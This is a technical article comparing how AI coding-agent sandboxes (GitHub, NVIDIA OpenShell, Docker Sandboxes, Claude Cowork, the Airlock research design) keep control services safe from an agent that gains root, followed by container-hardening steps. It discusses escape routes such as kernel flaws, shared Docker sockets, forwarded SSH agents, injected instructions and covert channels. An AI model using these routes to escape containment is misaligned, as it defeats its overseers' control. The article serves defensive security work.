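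Of the protections in GitHub's design, the staged writes are the most likely to still work after an agent takes over the runner. Write permission is given to later jobs, which start from a clean state, so an agent with root on the VM would find no write token to steal. It could falsify its stored proposals, but it could not give a job that posts comments permission to change code.

The second AI agent is a weaker check than the fixed limit of three pull requests. It normally uses the same AI engine as the first agent and has to read what the first one wrote, so hidden instructions could mislead both agents, but they would not affect the limit.

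### What NVIDIA keeps inside the machine and what it moves out

NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace is a reference design that companies can adapt to give each employee a virtual machine in which an agent can work unattended. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* puts the agent and its tools in the same virtual machine, inside a runtime sandbox called OpenShell that enforces the file and network rules. In the standard version, the credential proxy also runs inside the virtual machine.

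An employee's command first goes to an access broker outside the virtual machine. The broker checks the employee's company login and opens a short session over SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins. The agent then runs the command in the sandbox, where it can write only to its own home directory. It can install a programming library there, but a new system package generally requires a new machine image from the operator.

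When the agent sends a request to an outside model, the sandbox checks the destination against an allowlist, and the credential proxy adds the real key. A firewall outside the virtual machine then checks the destination against the same allowlist, so an agent that bypasses the sandbox's network rules still can't reach any other internet destinations. Requests to the company's internal services take a separate route back through the access broker.

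NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* treats the virtual machine's operating system as only "partially trusted" and considers which controls would remain if an attacker used a kernel flaw to gain root on the VM. From outside the machine, the operator could still detect unusual traffic, stop the machine, cancel the employee's login and replace the machine's image. The services outside would also continue to produce logs.

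However, the keys in a credential proxy inside the virtual machine would not be safe, so NVIDIA's regulated profile, a stricter version of the design, runs the proxy outside the machine. This adds another service to run and protect, which may be why NVIDIA does not require it for everyone.

The operator signs the sandbox's rules cryptographically, which lets a program detect altered rules. NVIDIA counts this as protection against tampering even after a kernel compromise, but the protection holds only if the signature is checked somewhere VM root does not control. Otherwise, VM root can replace or stop the program that checks it.

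### One kernel for the agent and its control services

In all three designs, the agent's container shares a kernel with the control services inside the virtual machine, so a kernel flaw that the agent can reach from its container may expose all of those services.

Adding more containers does not solve this. GitHub's separate containers for the firewall, the API proxy and the gateway are useful because a bug in one program does not automatically expose the others. A kernel flaw exposes all of them together. The practical difference between the designs is in what they keep elsewhere:

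| Design | What VM root could read, change or stop | What would still hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly.io Sprites | Storage, service manager and logs in the virtual machine, and possibly the network filter | The secrecy of connector tokens, limits on using them, and the power to destroy the Sprite |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Firewall, model token, tool credentials and logs still on the runner | Write permissions and checks in later jobs |
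| NVIDIA, standard version | Sandbox, credential proxy and logs in the virtual machine | Outer firewall, access broker, outside logs and the power to stop the machine |
| NVIDIA, regulated profile | Sandbox and logs in the virtual machine | The same controls, plus the secrecy of the keys |

The best argument against relying on a shared kernel comes from NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not*, which explains that each employee needs a separate virtual machine because an agent that escapes its sandbox could reach other workloads on the same kernel. A credential proxy on that kernel is just as exposed as another employee's work would be. The regulated profile applies the same reasoning to the proxy.

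However, a kernel flaw is harder to find and exploit than a badly chosen mount or an exposed Docker socket, and the owner can make it even harder. Updating the kernel promptly removes known flaws. Dropping capabilities and blocking system calls leaves less kernel code for the agent to attack. Running the work container under gVisor would leave even less, but would slow the container down.

### When this layout is enough

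Whether to accept the remaining risk depends mainly on what an agent with VM root could take. The layout is sensible for a temporary virtual machine that serves one person and holds little besides the project. The machine's credentials should expire soon and give access to very little, such as one repository and a model account with a spending limit. If the agent then gets VM root, the owner can revoke the credentials and delete the machine, and the loss is limited to the project and whatever the credentials allowed before they were revoked.

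The layout also suits agents that are more likely to make mistakes than to attack. If an agent deletes the wrong directory or changes the firewall to fix a failed download, a correctly configured container will usually confine the effects, and it adds almost no overhead. These accidents are probably far more common than kernel exploits.

Placing the control services in the agent's virtual machine is not enough if the machine holds a credential that could be used to do serious damage before anyone noticed, or if the owner needs reliable logs after a break-in. It is also a poor fit for an agent that must load kernel modules or run fully privileged containers, because such an agent has root on the virtual machine from the start, so the work container provides no protection.

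## Placing the control services outside the agent's virtual machine

A developer can prevent root in the agent's virtual machine from controlling the control services by running them on the host laptop, where the hypervisor separates them from the virtual machine. A company can run them on its own servers, and researchers have run them in a second virtual machine that supervises the first.

For this separation, the developer needs a host that can run extra programs, and the agent's virtual machine needs its own memory and disk space. A control service on the laptop also has to read messages from an untrusted program. A bug in that service could expose the laptop, whereas the same bug inside a temporary virtual machine would expose only that machine.

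### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes gives each coding agent `sudo` and a private Docker daemon in its own microVM. Docker treats the microVM as the primary trust boundary and keeps the network rules and credentials on the laptop, where a proxy applies them.

In the web application example, the agent installs the database library with `sudo` and builds the image with its own daemon. Neither step needs anything from the laptop except connections to the package server and the image registry. When the agent calls the model API, the request follows the path described in Docker's *Architecture*:

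1. The agent prepares the request with a placeholder where the API key should be.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy on the laptop.
3. The proxy compares the destination with the network policy and continues only if the policy permits it.
4. The proxy looks up the real key on the laptop and writes it over the placeholder.
5. The provider's response returns to the agent through the proxy, and the key stays on the laptop.

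VM root can change the placeholder and the microVM's network settings, but it cannot find the key, because the key never enters the microVM. Bypassing the proxy is also difficult, because all outgoing TCP traffic, including nearly all web and API traffic, passes through it. Docker blocks the other common protocols by default, and name lookups go to a resolver that applies the same policy.

Some programs ignore proxy settings. Docker sends their traffic through a second, transparent proxy that enforces the network policy but does not add credentials. These programs can therefore reach an approved API but still fail to log in, and checking the allowlist alone may not reveal why.

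The developer can stop the microVM from the laptop at any time. Prasakis found that Docker Sandboxes also lists every domain the sandbox has contacted, though the list does not include the commands the agent ran.

The main drawback is duplication. Each sandbox has its own kernel, daemon and image cache, so two agents working on the same project each store the same base image. Installed packages stay until the developer deletes the sandbox, which saves reinstalling them but also preserves anything harmful that the agent installed.

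### Why the laptop's Docker socket should stay on the laptop

Each agent has a private Docker daemon because sharing the laptop's daemon socket with the microVM would undo the separation. The private daemon has to download the project's images again, even though the laptop probably already has a daemon with those images in its cache.

The laptop's daemon starts containers on the laptop, even if the request comes from inside a virtual machine. The agent could therefore run a container outside the microVM without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. That container could have the developer's files attached, and Docker's proxy would not check its connections.

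The private daemon accepts the same commands but has authority only over the microVM, which an agent with `sudo` controls anyway. Docker's comparison of the alternatives lists a shared socket as suitable only for trusted tools.

### Connections that remain open to the laptop

Docker's design still connects the microVM to the laptop in several ways that an agent can use without escaping the microVM. The most obvious is the project directory, where the agent's edits reach the laptop unless the developer chooses a mode that keeps them in the microVM.

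Another is the SSH agent, a program on the laptop that proves the developer's identity to remote servers. Docker forwards it to the microVM by default. The private keys stay on the laptop, but any process in the microVM can use the SSH agent to sign a login. If the developer's key gives write access to twenty repositories on the same server, the coding agent can push to all twenty. In the running example, the developer should turn forwarding off and let the proxy add a token for the one repository.

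Local tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) run on the laptop, not in the microVM. An agent can call a tool's functions through a gateway, and those functions run with the laptop's permissions, so Docker advises developers to treat these tools as trusted. A tool that queries one database adds little risk, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands would give the agent access to the developer's account.

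Sandboxes can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. An agent that can write to the store can change what an agent in another sandbox later reads or runs. Docker's documentation describes the default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so a developer should set the access mode explicitly.

The default network policy is also broad. One entry, `*.googleapis.com`, covers many Google services unrelated to AI. A proxy on the laptop enforces this entry reliably, but the agent could still send data to any of those services.

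### Claude Cowork with the agent inside the machine

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers, who usually cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so it wanted a fixed boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using Apple's hypervisor on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. The only parts of the laptop visible inside it were the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the laptop's keychain.

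In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. This program sends the conversation to the model, carries out the action the model specifies and returns the result. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can make that process run a command without the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no such process, so no component could exempt a command from running inside the machine.

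Two of the six isolation mechanisms mentioned earlier operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still hold if the agent had root in the machine. The kernel enforces the other four, which Anthropic keeps minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation. The hypervisor is presumably one of the outer two, and the limits on which folders the laptop shares would also hold.

It is less clear whether Cowork's network filter runs outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the virtual machine in local sessions enforces "its own network egress filtering", along with system-call restrictions and a separate user for each session. If the filter runs inside the machine, root there could turn it off. Docker's proxy is protected from this because it runs on the laptop.

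The same weakness affects Anthropic's fix for the file-upload attack described earlier. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the machine's own session token. It put the proxy there because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That is a good reason to keep the check off Anthropic's servers, but a proxy running on the laptop, outside the virtual machine, could check for the same token and would be out of reach of the virtual machine's root user.

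### Moving the agent loop to the laptop

In the first design, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the laptop and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now still answer the user and help diagnose the fault.

Anthropic also moved local MCP tools out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and could break when the machine's software changed. Some also had to work with programs on the laptop. As in Docker's design, these tools now run with the laptop's permissions.

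Anthropic says the change to the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still applies file and network controls to the code that the agent runs. This is true of shell commands, but the loop itself now reads and writes files in the user's connected folders and fetches web pages directly on the laptop. The application's permission checks, not the hypervisor, restrict those actions.

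Li and colleagues found that coding agents could bypass such a check in the file tool by using the shell. Cowork is better protected against this because its shell runs inside the virtual machine, where most of the laptop's files are not visible. The remaining risk is a mistake in the permission checks, which are newer and less tested than a hypervisor.

Moving the loop out of the virtual machine also has a security benefit that Anthropic does not claim. The loop keeps a record of every command it sends to the machine, and code running as root there cannot change that record or keep the loop running after the user closes it. This makes the log and the stop control more secure than when the loop ran beside the agent's code.

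Both versions are a problem for companies that monitor their laptops with endpoint detection software, which checks for suspicious programs and files. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Any company that gives an agent its own virtual machine is likely to have this problem.

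### Cowork sessions in the cloud

TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that Anthropic began running Cowork sessions in the cloud by default in July 2026. The agent loop and the code execution now run together again, in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers that the company destroys when the session ends.

The important controls are outside that sandbox. Anthropic sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as email, run on the server, so their tokens never enter the sandbox. The sandbox holds only session tokens, which expire within hours. An agent with root in the sandbox could misuse those tokens until they expired, but it could not change the rule that sends traffic through the proxy.

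If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it requests it through the Claude desktop app, which must be open. The app gives access only to folders that the user has connected and checks each request against the user's permissions. This protects the rest of the computer well, but the contents of any file the agent opens go to Anthropic's servers. Some companies will not accept this, even if the sandbox works well.

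Local sessions remain for existing desktop deployments. On the Pro and Max plans, they cover only tasks that users started on their own device before October 6, 2026. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, users with the new combined chat and Cowork interface cannot choose to run a task locally.

### OpenShell's separate supervisor

OpenShell, the sandbox in NVIDIA's workspace design, has changed where its main control service, the supervisor, runs. In an earlier version, described in NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. By October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor as running "completely separate to the sandbox".

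The newer version has four parts that matter here:

- **Gateway:** the user creates agents, sets policies and supplies credentials through this program.
- **Supervisor:** each agent has one. It checks outgoing requests, adds the real credentials, opens the connections and passes the data back.
- **Sandbox:** this is the isolated environment, usually a container, in which the agent works.
- **Broker:** this small program without root runs in the sandbox and starts the agent. It catches the agent's attempts to open network connections and forwards them to the supervisor. It also limits which files the agent can open.

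Another program, the compute driver, starts the sandbox and the supervisor. It blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor, so an agent that disables the broker still cannot reach the internet directly.

However, "separate" can mean just two containers on one kernel. The new version protects better against an agent that takes over its sandbox, but whether it protects against an agent with root on the VM depends on where the compute driver puts the supervisor.

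NVIDIA also offers a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy permits more than the organization intended. It can catch an overly permissive rule before an agent uses it, but it does not protect the supervisor that enforces the rule.

For data centers, NVIDIA has moved some enforcement onto separate hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentry that runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a network device with its own processors. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, this device is on the path between the agent and its model, so Sentry can monitor the traffic and quarantine an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Root access to the agent's machine does not include root access to the device. However, Sentry needs supported hardware, so a developer with an ordinary laptop cannot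 use it.

### Airlock's second virtual machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) adapts OpenShell so that a complete takeover of the agent's virtual machine would not expose the supervisor. The agent, broker and sandbox run in a workload VM. The gateway, supervisor and compute driver run in a second machine, the Airlock VM.

Both virtual machines are confidential, meaning that the processor protects their memory from the host. Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology. A small piece of trusted firmware manages the two machines' memory and lets them share one region that the host cannot read.

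In the threat model, the attacker may control the agent from the start and may have taken over the workload VM's kernel. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and may cooperate with the agent. The design trusts only the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, and it assumes that the user has chosen sensible policies.

The workload VM has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It reaches the outside world through two virtual devices that the Airlock VM operates.

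The socket device carries network requests. When the agent pushes code, the broker intercepts the connection attempt and sends it through this device. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, replaces a fake token with the real one and opens the connection from the Airlock VM's own network card. If the agent takes over the broker, it can send false requests, but the supervisor checks these like any others. Programs in the Airlock VM always start the connections between the two VMs, so the Airlock VM refuses any that the workload VM tries to start.

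The file-system device carries the workload VM's read and write requests to the Airlock VM, which checks them against the user's file policy before serving them. The workload VM's entire file system is a directory in the Airlock VM. In ordinary OpenShell, the broker's file limits apply only to the agent, and the workload's own kernel enforces them. Airlock's policy applies to every process in the workload VM and still holds even if the agent takes over that kernel.

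Airlock tolerates an agent with VM root, but its prototype does not give the agent root. The sandbox runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities and no way to regain them, so the agent in the running example could not install its system package. A developer could probably relax this restriction without losing much security, because Airlock's protections do not depend on the workload VM's kernel.

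### What Airlock leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and flaws in the processor or its firmware. They also exclude denial of service, because the host still decides when each machine runs and can delay or halt either one. This control is useful to a developer who trusts the laptop, since the laptop can still stop the agent.

Airlock's guarantees also do not cover misuse of an approved service. If the policy allows the agent to push to a repository, Airlock cannot distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. The design also does not remove every covert channel. The workload VM still contacts the host when it uses certain simulated hardware, and an agent working with a malicious host could hide data in those contacts or in their timing. Data on disk needs separate protection.

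The threat of a malicious host matters even to developers who trust their own laptops, as most do, because the agent could take over the laptop through a flaw in the hypervisor. The tokens in the Airlock VM would then remain secret, unlike those in Docker's design. The agent could still read the developer's other files on the laptop, because they are outside the Airlock VM.

Moving the supervisor into a second machine also limits the damage if the agent exploits a bug in the supervisor. The agent would gain control of the Airlock VM but not automatically of the laptop. A developer could get the same protection from an ordinary second virtual machine, without special hardware, provided that the agent can't break out through the hypervisor.

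Airlock also adds about 12,600 lines of code across the firmware, kernels and services. Containment depends on this code working correctly, except for the part that runs in the workload VM. In Anthropic's experience, established hypervisors and system-call filters held, while its custom proxy failed. Airlock's new firmware and device code has had far less testing than those components, so its stronger design does not yet make it safer.

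### Airlock's speed on a prototype

The two virtual machines have to notify each other whenever one has data for the other. Abdollahi and colleagues sent 50,000 such signals and replies and found that Airlock's direct method reduced the median round trip to 9.9 microseconds, from 38.5 microseconds when signals pass through the host. This comparison shows that Airlock connects two machines efficiently, but it doesn't show that two machines are faster than one.

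In the socket measurements, two programs on either side of Airlock's boundary exchanged data at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, 51–70% slower than two programs in the same virtual machine. Very short messages were slightly faster with Airlock, but a 256-kilobyte exchange took more than twice as long. Putting the two programs in separate containers on one kernel, as OpenShell normally does, changed the results by no more than 13%.

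Most file operations slowed by 14% or less. The exception was a test in which the program waited for every small write to reach the disk, and throughput fell by 35%. Databases often write this way, so a test database run by an agent might be noticeably slower.

The effect on complete tasks was smaller. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran 12 tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. A task that mostly compiles code would probably slow down more. The tests did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the 7% does not include Airlock's tamper-proof log.

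The researchers had no access to a commercial processor with the necessary Arm features, so they measured speed on a Radxa development board, using software that emulates the missing hardware protection. They describe the results as a "best-effort approximation". They expect real hardware to be faster, mainly because it could deliver signals from the disk and network card without involving the host. That is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the tests on such a processor.

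### Whether developers will use a separate machine

A strong boundary helps only the people who use it, and most coding-agent users in the informal survey mentioned earlier were not using a sandbox. Prasakis ran the survey to guide the design of SideKernel, his own microVM sandbox for Macs. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower among developers in general.

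About 60% of people without a sandbox had never considered using one, and roughly a quarter thought the protection was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were about network connections and having to set up tools and logins from scratch (8 people each), followed by file sharing (7). Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

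OpenAI chose a different design for Codex, its coding agent, partly to avoid these problems. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers have heavily customized laptops and that reproducing such a setup in a container can take work. Codex therefore runs commands directly on the laptop, and the operating system restricts what they can do. By default, the commands can write only in the project and cannot use the network.

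OpenAI acknowledges that commands can still read most of the user's other files, which may include API keys. This compromise suits an agent that edits code with tools the developer has already installed, but not one that needs root, because an agent with root on the laptop could remove the restrictions.

SideKernel tries to remove the inconvenience of running the agent in a virtual machine. It shares the current folder automatically, makes the agent's test servers available on the laptop and lets the user save installed packages for later sessions. A proxy on the laptop keeps Claude's login out of the microVM, except briefly if the user first logs in there.

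However, its network control only lets the user allow all traffic or block everything except Claude's API. The user cannot write an allowlist, so the agent in the running example would need full internet access just to reach its package server.

Prasakis also tested five sandboxes for 23 features related to the users' complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and ran the tests himself, so he tried to limit bias by recording only whether each feature existed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how pleasant the products are to use, but they show that a separate machine can still have many features.

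### The layouts compared

For a developer who trusts the laptop and wants an agent to install packages and build images, Docker's layout currently offers the best balance. Airlock protects more, but it needs hardware that its researchers could not obtain. The shared virtual machine is still useful when the developer has no access to the host.

| Layout | Protection against VM root | Cost | Convenience |
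| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control services in the agent's virtual machine | Only the controls that the owner keeps elsewhere | Very little overhead | Works on a rented machine, but the agent can have root only in its container |
| Docker Sandboxes | Network rule, secrecy of keys, stop control, and files the laptop has not shared | A microVM, a Docker daemon and an image cache for each agent | The agent can install packages and build images freely |
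| Cowork, agent loop in the virtual machine | Secrecy of the user's credentials and files the laptop has not shared, but possibly not the network rule | A full virtual machine that security software cannot inspect | Users need not judge commands, but Cowork fails if the machine does |
| Cowork, agent loop on the laptop | As above, plus a record of commands, but file tools rely on the application's checks | As above | Claude still responds if the virtual machine fails |
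| Cowork in the cloud | Network rule and secrecy of connector tokens | Files that the agent opens go to Anthropic's servers | Runs while the laptop is closed, but needs the desktop app for local files |
| OpenShell, separate containers on one kernel | None from the supervisor, which VM root can control | Up to 13% difference in socket tests | Needs no second virtual machine |
| Airlock | Network and file rules, secrecy of keys, and logs, even with a malicious host | Tasks 7% slower on a prototype, plus a second virtual machine | Runs existing agents, but needs a processor with Arm's confidential computing features |

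## Configuring the work container so that its root stays local

Control services that share the agent's virtual machine are safe only if root in the work container has no authority over the rest of the machine. Docker's defaults do not guarantee this, because they leave the user namespace off. The five steps below configure the container in Docker and include the equivalent settings for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines.

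### Step 1: Map the container's user IDs

A user namespace has a map that links its own user IDs to IDs outside it. Each line of the map lists the first ID inside, the first ID outside and how many IDs the line covers. The line `0 100000 65536` covers 65,536 IDs, each 100,000 higher outside the container than inside.

| User ID in the work container | ID in the virtual machine with this map | ID in the virtual machine without a user namespace |
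| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (container root) | 100000, an ordinary user | 0, the machine's real root |
| 1000 | 101000 | 1000 |
| 65535 | 165535 | 65535 |

The kernel reports user ID 0 to a program in the container, so package managers work as usual. When the program opens a file, the kernel checks the permissions for user 100000.

The map has no entry for the machine's real root, so a file that real root owns appears in the container to belong to user 65534, the number Linux normally shows for an unmapped ID. According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, container root can override a file's permissions only if the file's user and group are both mapped. Ordinary permissions apply to any other file.

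Suppose a badly chosen mount exposes the firewall's configuration, which everyone may read, and a key that only real root may read. With a user namespace, the agent can read the configuration but can't change it or read the key. Switching to user 65534 inside the container doesn't help, because that is user 165534 outside. Without a user namespace, user 0 in the container is also user 0 outside, so container root could read both files and, if the mount is writable, change them.

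In Docker, the owner creates an account, here called `agentmap`, and adds the line `agentmap:100000:65536` to both `/etc/subuid` for users and `/etc/subgid` for groups. The owner then adds `"userns-remap": "agentmap"` to the Docker daemon's configuration and restarts the daemon. According to Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, this hides existing images and containers, so it is best done on a new installation. The new IDs also need write access to the shared project directory.

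In Kubernetes, the setting is `hostUsers: false`. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that the feature was ready for general use. Kubernetes assigns the ID ranges, normally above 65535, because most Linux systems use the lower IDs for their own accounts. An owner who sets a custom range must start it at a multiple of 65536, so Kubernetes would reject a range starting at 100000.

Two ID ranges should never overlap, or a process in one container might get access to another container's files. Kubernetes gives each pod (a group of containers that run together) its own range. Docker applies a single range to everything the daemon starts, so a credential proxy in a neighbouring container would have the same outside IDs as the agent. It is better to run the proxy outside that daemon, under its own account.

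The easiest check is to read `/proc/self/uid_map` in the container. If it contains `0 0 4294967295`, the container's user IDs are not being remapped. The owner should also list the agent's processes from the virtual machine, since an agent with container root could falsify the output of its own tools. Those processes should belong to user 100000, not root.

Datadog's *Containers should not share the host's user namespaces* recommends checking each container's `UsernsMode` in Docker. The value `host` means that someone has turned mapping off for that container. An empty value does not prove that mapping is on, because Docker shares the machine's user namespace by default. If `sudo` suddenly stops working in a container, that can also be a sign that mapping is off. Turning mapping off for one container leaves its files with the mapped owner, and `sudo` does not run unless user 0 owns the `sudo`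 file.

### Step 2: Drop the capabilities that the agent doesn't need

The first process in a new user namespace has every Linux capability, but only over what that namespace governs. The kernel records which user namespace owns each of the container's other namespaces, such as those for its network and hostname. The owner is the user namespace in which the creating process was running. When a program tries to change the hostname, the kernel checks whether the program has the necessary capability in the user namespace that owns the hostname namespace.

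A container root with `CAP_NET_ADMIN` can therefore reconfigure the container's own network but not the virtual machine's firewall. It can also delete any firewall rules inside the container's network, so the egress allowlist must not depend on those rules alone.

Some resources belong to no namespace, including the system clock and the list of loaded kernel modules. Only a process with the right capability in the machine's initial user namespace can change them, so `CAP_SYS_MODULE` has no effect in the work container. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` still allows the container to mount some kinds of file system, such as temporary ones in memory, but not a disk.

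Dropping capabilities is still worthwhile because it leaves less kernel code for the agent to attack. It also limits the agent's privileges if someone later turns the mapping off, since the remaining capabilities will then apply to the whole virtual machine.

Anthropic gives an example of a hardened container that drops every capability and runs the agent as user 1000. This suits an agent that edits code, but not one that has to install a database library. For an agent with root, a sensible approach is to drop everything and then restore a few:

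| Capability | Setting | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `CAP_CHOWN`, `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, `CAP_FOWNER`, `CAP_FSETID` | Keep | Package managers set the ownership and permissions of files |
| `CAP_SETUID`, `CAP_SETGID` | Keep | Databases and other services switch to their own accounts |
| `CAP_KILL`, `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Keep | The agent stops services and opens low-numbered ports |
| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Drop | It covers more kernel operations than any other capability |
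| `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, `CAP_NET_RAW` | Drop | The job does not require new network rules or hand-made packets |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Drop unless a debugger needs it | It gives access to other processes' memory |
| `CAP_SYS_MODULE`, `CAP_SYS_TIME`, `CAP_MKNOD` | Drop | They are useless with the mapping and dangerous without it |

A few packages also need `CAP_SETFCAP`, which lets an installer attach capabilities to a program file. The owner can add it if an installation fails for that reason.

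The engine has to remove the other capabilities from the container's bounding set, which limits what a process can gain by starting a new program. If it removed them only from the capabilities in current use, root could regain them by starting a new program, because the kernel normally gives such a program everything in the bounding set. According to the Linux man-pages, a process cannot restore a capability to that set after dropping it. Docker's `--cap-drop` option changes the bounding set before the agent starts.

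If the container has only the eight capabilities marked "Keep", the `CapBnd` line in its `/proc/self/status` should end in `4fb`, with only zeros before it. A privileged container has a long row of `f`s instead. If the owner has dropped too many capabilities, package installation usually fails with "Operation not permitted".

### Step 3: Filter system calls and block new privileges

Capabilities do not cover every risky system call, so Docker also applies a filter called seccomp. By default it blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, including some that affect things all containers share, such as the clock and the kernel's store of keys. Docker also blocks io_uring, a fast way to read and write data, because flaws in it have allowed programs to break out of containers. The filter also stops a container from creating new namespaces.

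A custom seccomp filter could block more, but Docker advises against changing the default. That is good advice for a coding agent, whose needs are hard to predict. The more likely mistake is starting the container with `seccomp=unconfined` to make one program work, which disables the filter entirely.

Docker's response to "Copy Fail" (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface, shows the limits of filtering. Docker blocked the interface and an older system call that could also reach it. Blocking the older call broke 32-bit programs, so Docker removed that block in version 29.4.3 and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that can also deny access to the interface. Docker still told users that updating the kernel was "the real fix". Until the owner installs the update, the control services on that kernel depend on the filter to block every route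 to the flaw.

The `no-new-privileges` option stops a process from gaining privileges by starting a special program such as `sudo`. It is most useful for services that the agent runs as ordinary users, because it keeps a fault in one of them from leading to container root this way. It does little to restrict an agent that is already container root. Because `sudo` doesn't work with the option on, the owner has to either turn the option on and run the agent as container root, or leave it off and run the agent as an ordinary user with `sudo`. Either choice is reasonable with the mapping in place.

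In `/proc/self/status`, the line `Seccomp: 2` means that a filter is active, and `NoNewPrivs: 1` means that the second option is on. Running `unshare`, the command that creates namespaces, tests the filter in practice. Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 6* shows that `unshare` fails under Docker's default filter and succeeds when the filter is off.

### Step 4: Remove privileged mode, raw devices and engine sockets

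Privileged mode gives a container back nearly everything the first three steps took away. When ID mapping is on, Docker refuses to run a privileged container unless the owner also adds `--userns=host`, which turns the mapping off. An owner who adds that option to get past the error message makes the agent's root the same as the virtual machine's root.

A raw device, such as the virtual machine's disk, is dangerous because programs can read and write its contents without going through file permissions. Kubernetes does not allow raw disks in a pod with its own user namespace, and according to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, such a pod also cannot share the virtual machine's network or process list. Docker also refuses to share the network or process list when mapping is on. The owner still has to check for devices that someone added by hand with `--device`.

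ID mapping doesn't protect against an engine's control socket, because the daemon carries out requests with its own authority, not the agent's. Mounting the socket as read-only keeps the socket file from being replaced, but programs can still send requests through it. Anthropic's example relies on this when it mounts its proxy's socket as read-only. The same caution applies to the sockets of other engines, such as containerd and Podman.

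If the agent can run `docker ps` and see its own work container in the list, it is connected to the engine that controls that container. When run from the virtual machine, `docker inspect` should show `Privileged` as false and no unexpected devices or mounts.

With the mapping already in the daemon's configuration, a suitable command for the work container is:

```bash
docker run -it --name work \
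  --cap-drop ALL \
  --cap-add CHOWN --cap-add DAC_OVERRIDE \
  --cap-add FOWNER --cap-add FSETID \
  --cap-add SETUID --cap-add SETGID \
  --cap-add KILL --cap-add NET_BIND_SERVICE \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 4g --pids-limit 500 \
  -v /srv/project:/workspace \
  agent-image
```

The default system-call filter applies without an extra option. The memory and process limits keep a runaway build from starving the proxy and the log writer, and the owner should adjust them to the project. This command covers only the container's privileges, so the container's network still needs an egress allowlist.

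### Step 5: Decide how the agent will build images

The agent can now install packages and run services in the container, but a Docker daemon will probably not start inside it. The daemon has to create namespaces and mount file systems, and the previous steps prevent both. An agent that must build images, like the one in the running example, can use a nested engine, a rootless engine or a separate machine.

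A **nested engine** runs inside the work container, so the containers it starts stay within the agent's boundary. It usually runs in privileged mode, which can let root in the work container break out into the virtual machine. Sysbox, an alternative program for starting containers, gives every container a user namespace. Docker's *How does it work?* describes a Docker Desktop feature that uses Sysbox, and claims that with it even a privileged container cannot break into the surrounding virtual machine or other containers.

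Nesting also requires more user IDs. Linux allows up to 32 levels of user namespaces, but each level can use only IDs that the level above it has. If the work container has 65,536 IDs, an inner container with a full range would take all of them, so its IDs would overlap with those of the work container's own users. Kubernetes lets the owner assign more, and its example of 1,048,576 IDs per pod is enough for 16 full ranges. If the range is too small, a build may fail while unpacking an image because a file's owner has no mapping.

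A **rootless engine** runs both the daemon and its containers without the virtual machine's root. It can run beside the work container under an ordinary account, with its socket shared with the agent. Root inside the containers it creates usually maps to that account on the virtual machine, so the agent can read anything the account can. The engine should therefore have a new account used for nothing else, not the developer's or the credential proxy's. Traffic from these containers also bypasses the work container's network, so the virtual machine's firewall must apply the same egress allowlist to the engine's account.

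A **separate machine** gives the strongest protection. The agent sends its build file and code to a temporary virtual machine and gets back an image or an error message. This machine belongs inside the agent's boundary, so it should hold no credentials and have the same egress allowlist as the agent. Sending files back and forth makes each build slower, and someone has to create and delete the machines.

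On a laptop, running a private engine in the agent's own microVM, as Docker Sandboxes does, avoids most of this work. On a rented virtual machine, a separate builder is the best choice if the provider can start one quickly. Otherwise, a rootless engine is easier to keep apart from the control services than a privileged container.

### Should the agent be able to create user namespaces?

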